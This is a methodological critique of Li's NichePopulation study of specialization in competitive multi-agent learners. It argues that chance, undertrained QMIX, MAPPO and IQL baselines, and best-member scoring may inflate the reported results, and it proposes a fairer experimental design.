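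Chance could account for much of the score at λ = 0. Suppose a learner's wins fall at random among four equally common regimes. Under the update rule in Li's worked example, the first win raises SI by 0.013, and later wins raise it by at least that much on average until some affinities approach their minimum of 0.01. About 25 random wins would then be enough for an SI of 0.33, and with eight learners and 500 rounds, the average learner wins 62 times.

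If the experiments used this rule rather than the one in Li's main text, the scores at λ = 0 are not evidence that learners differ in skill. A rule that pulled affinities back toward a learner's actual win rates would produce much less specialization by chance. The random learners' low score suggests that either the code uses a gentler rule or their SI was calculated another way.

### How little the baselines trained

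Li argues that the comparison is fair because every method had the same number of learners and rounds and the same random seeds, and the baselines used published settings. Li did not tune the baselines and concedes that tuning might raise their SI, but says the gap is too large for tuning to change the main finding.

However, these methods use the same 500 rounds very differently. Rashid and colleagues start QMIX with entirely random actions and lower the exploration rate from 1 to 0.05 over 50,000 steps. After 500 steps the rate is still 0.99, so a learner would use its learned values for about two of its 500 choices and make the rest at random. If QMIX and IQL both followed this schedule with the same seeds, they might have made the same random choices. That would help explain why their scores are identical, but not why the scores differ so much between data sets.

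The agents would also have learned little in 500 rounds. QMIX trains on batches of 32 stored episodes, so the number of updates depends on how Li divided the rounds into episodes. If all 500 formed a single episode, QMIX could never have drawn a full batch. If each round was its own episode, QMIX would have made roughly 470 updates and changed its target network twice. MAPPO has a similar difficulty because it discards each batch after use and needs large ones to do well. The evaluation protocol of Gorsane and colleagues allows 2 million steps for methods with a replay buffer, 4,000 times as many as the 500 rounds here.

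A round could contain many steps of experience for the baselines, but this is unlikely because they ran 500 rounds in 3.7 seconds on an Apple M1 Pro chip, or about 7 milliseconds per round.

Settings that suit StarCraft battles may not suit a choice among five forecasting methods. Even within StarCraft, the settings matter a great deal. According to a table on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, fine-tuning raised QMIX's win rate from 0% to 100% on the corridor map and from 0% to 93% on 6h vs 8z. The 6h vs 8z result used an exploration schedule ten times as long as the usual one. A run of 500 rounds would need a much shorter schedule.

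Li also counts efficiency as an advantage of NichePopulation, which ran four times as fast as the baselines (0.9 seconds against 3.7) and used about 1 MB of memory instead of 384 to 512 MB. These gaps mostly come from comparing small tables with neural networks. With four regimes and five methods, a table-based independent Q-learner needs only 20 values, fewer than the 40 numbers a NichePopulation learner stores for its beliefs. Tan's original method was table-based, so it would have been a natural baseline.

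### Why a good team might not specialize

Better training might not raise the baselines' SI and could even lower it, because these methods optimize only the shared reward. If every learner can tell which regime it is in, as NichePopulation's learners can, and nothing limits how many may use the same method, the team does best when each learner picks the best method for the current regime. All eight learners would then behave identically and be equally good in every regime, so an SI of 0 would indicate successful training.

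In Li's cryptocurrency example, such a generalist uses long momentum when prices rise or fall and mean reversion otherwise. It earns 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70 in the four regimes, an average of 0.825 if they are equally common. The best fixed methods, short and long momentum, both average 0.625, so a single learner that switches methods earns 32% more without a population.

Li claims that specialized populations perform better but reports no task score for QMIX, MAPPO or IQL. The average improvement of 26.5% is measured against eight learners that all use the single best fixed method, so it includes whatever a generalist would gain by switching methods. Li lists the lack of such a comparison as a limitation of the study. Li writes that an oracle that always used the right method for the regime would show how much performance is achievable, and that a group of learners without competition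 would separate the effect of competition from the effect of having several learners.

The measures of method specialization can't settle the question either. When Li computes SI over methods instead of regimes, the cryptocurrency learners score 0.361. The generalist above, which uses two of five methods equally often, would score 0.57, making it more specialized than Li's specialists. Li's populations also used an average of 79% of the available methods on these data, and Li takes such breadth as a sign of division of labor. But the generalist needs only 40%, and broader coverage means some learners are using worse methods.

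Scoring a population by its best member in each round can also overstate its performance. NichePopulation picks its winner after the results are in, which a user who needs a forecast can't do. Suppose eight learners use the same method and their results differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, as in Li's example. The best of the eight will on average score 0.21 above the method's true value.

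Li also states some limits on how far the results extend. Li defined the regimes by hand, with simple rules such as moving-average crossovers, and chose the five methods separately for each data set. The theory assumes that regime frequencies stay constant over time. Li tested only the winner-take-all rule and expects that softer competition, in which several learners update in each round, would produce less specialization.

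### A fair test

A better comparison would use two versions of the task, one where specialization doesn't help and one where it does. In the first, as in Li's study, each learner sees the regime and can change its method every round. In the second, each learner commits to one method for a whole episode, and the team earns the value of the most suitable method that any of its learners chose. With the cryptocurrency values and equally common regimes, a team that commits to a single method earns 0.625, while a team that includes both long momentum and mean reversion earns 0.825. Specialists therefore add 0.2, the kind of advantage that Amir and colleagues call a heterogeneity gain.

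The comparison needs enough conditions to separate the effects of competition, the bonus and the learning algorithm.

| Population | What it tests |
|---|---|
| NichePopulation with λ = 0 and λ = 0.3 | The effect of the bonus |
| The same learners, all updating in every round, with and without the bonus | The effect of letting only winners learn |
| One trained learner copied eight times | How well a team does with no differences at all |
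| IQL with tables | Whether neural networks are a handicap on a small task |
| IQL, QMIX and MAPPO, each with shared and with separate networks | The effect of the algorithm and of sharing |
| Random choices | The level of specialization that arises by chance |
| The best method in every regime | The highest achievable score |

*The Extended PyMARL Codebase for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a package that includes IQL, QMIX and MAPPO. Users can switch off parameter sharing and add custom tasks through a common interface.

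1. **Tuning.** Each method gets the same number of trial runs, including trials of the exploration schedule. Researchers choose the settings by team return, not by SI, because the cooperative methods don't aim at specialization. The runs for the final comparison use new seeds.
2. **Training length.** All methods train until their returns level off, and the researchers measure specialization at several points along the way. A single stopping point can mislead, since Davtyan and colleagues found that larger populations of their image networks specialized later than smaller ones, and that networks with more parameters specialized earlier. Runs at λ = 0 should continue well past 500 rounds to see whether they catch up.
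3. **Test data.** The learners stop learning and then all face the same sequence of rounds, taken from a later period than the training data. Rewards should come from actual forecasting errors, not from fixed values plus noise as in Li's worked example.
4. **Measuring specialization.** The researchers compute the mutual information between the regime and the learner that did best in each round, corrected for chance. This measure doesn't depend on stored affinities.
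5. **Measuring the workload.** The comparison also needs a utilization score like that of Davtyan and colleagues, because it can move in the opposite direction to specialization. When some kinds of image were much more common than others, their specialization score fell to 0.75 while utilization rose to 0.93. A fair test should likewise include data with unequal regimes, to check that the learners don't all crowd into the most common one.
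6. **Measuring performance.** Each population needs a rule that picks one learner before the outcome is known, for example the one with the best record in the current regime during training. The team's score is that learner's average result, reported overall and for each regime.
7. **Reporting.** The researchers report differences in specialization and performance instead of ratios, with confidence intervals over at least ten training runs.

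In the first version of the task, the baseline is a population of copies of one learner. If NichePopulation specialized strongly but earned less than this baseline, competition would have produced specialists while lowering the team's return. In the second version, if the cooperative methods matched NichePopulation in both return and specialization, they would have shown that they can divide the work when the reward requires it. If they stayed below 0.825 even after tuning and NichePopulation reached it, competition would have solved a problem that shared-reward training did not.
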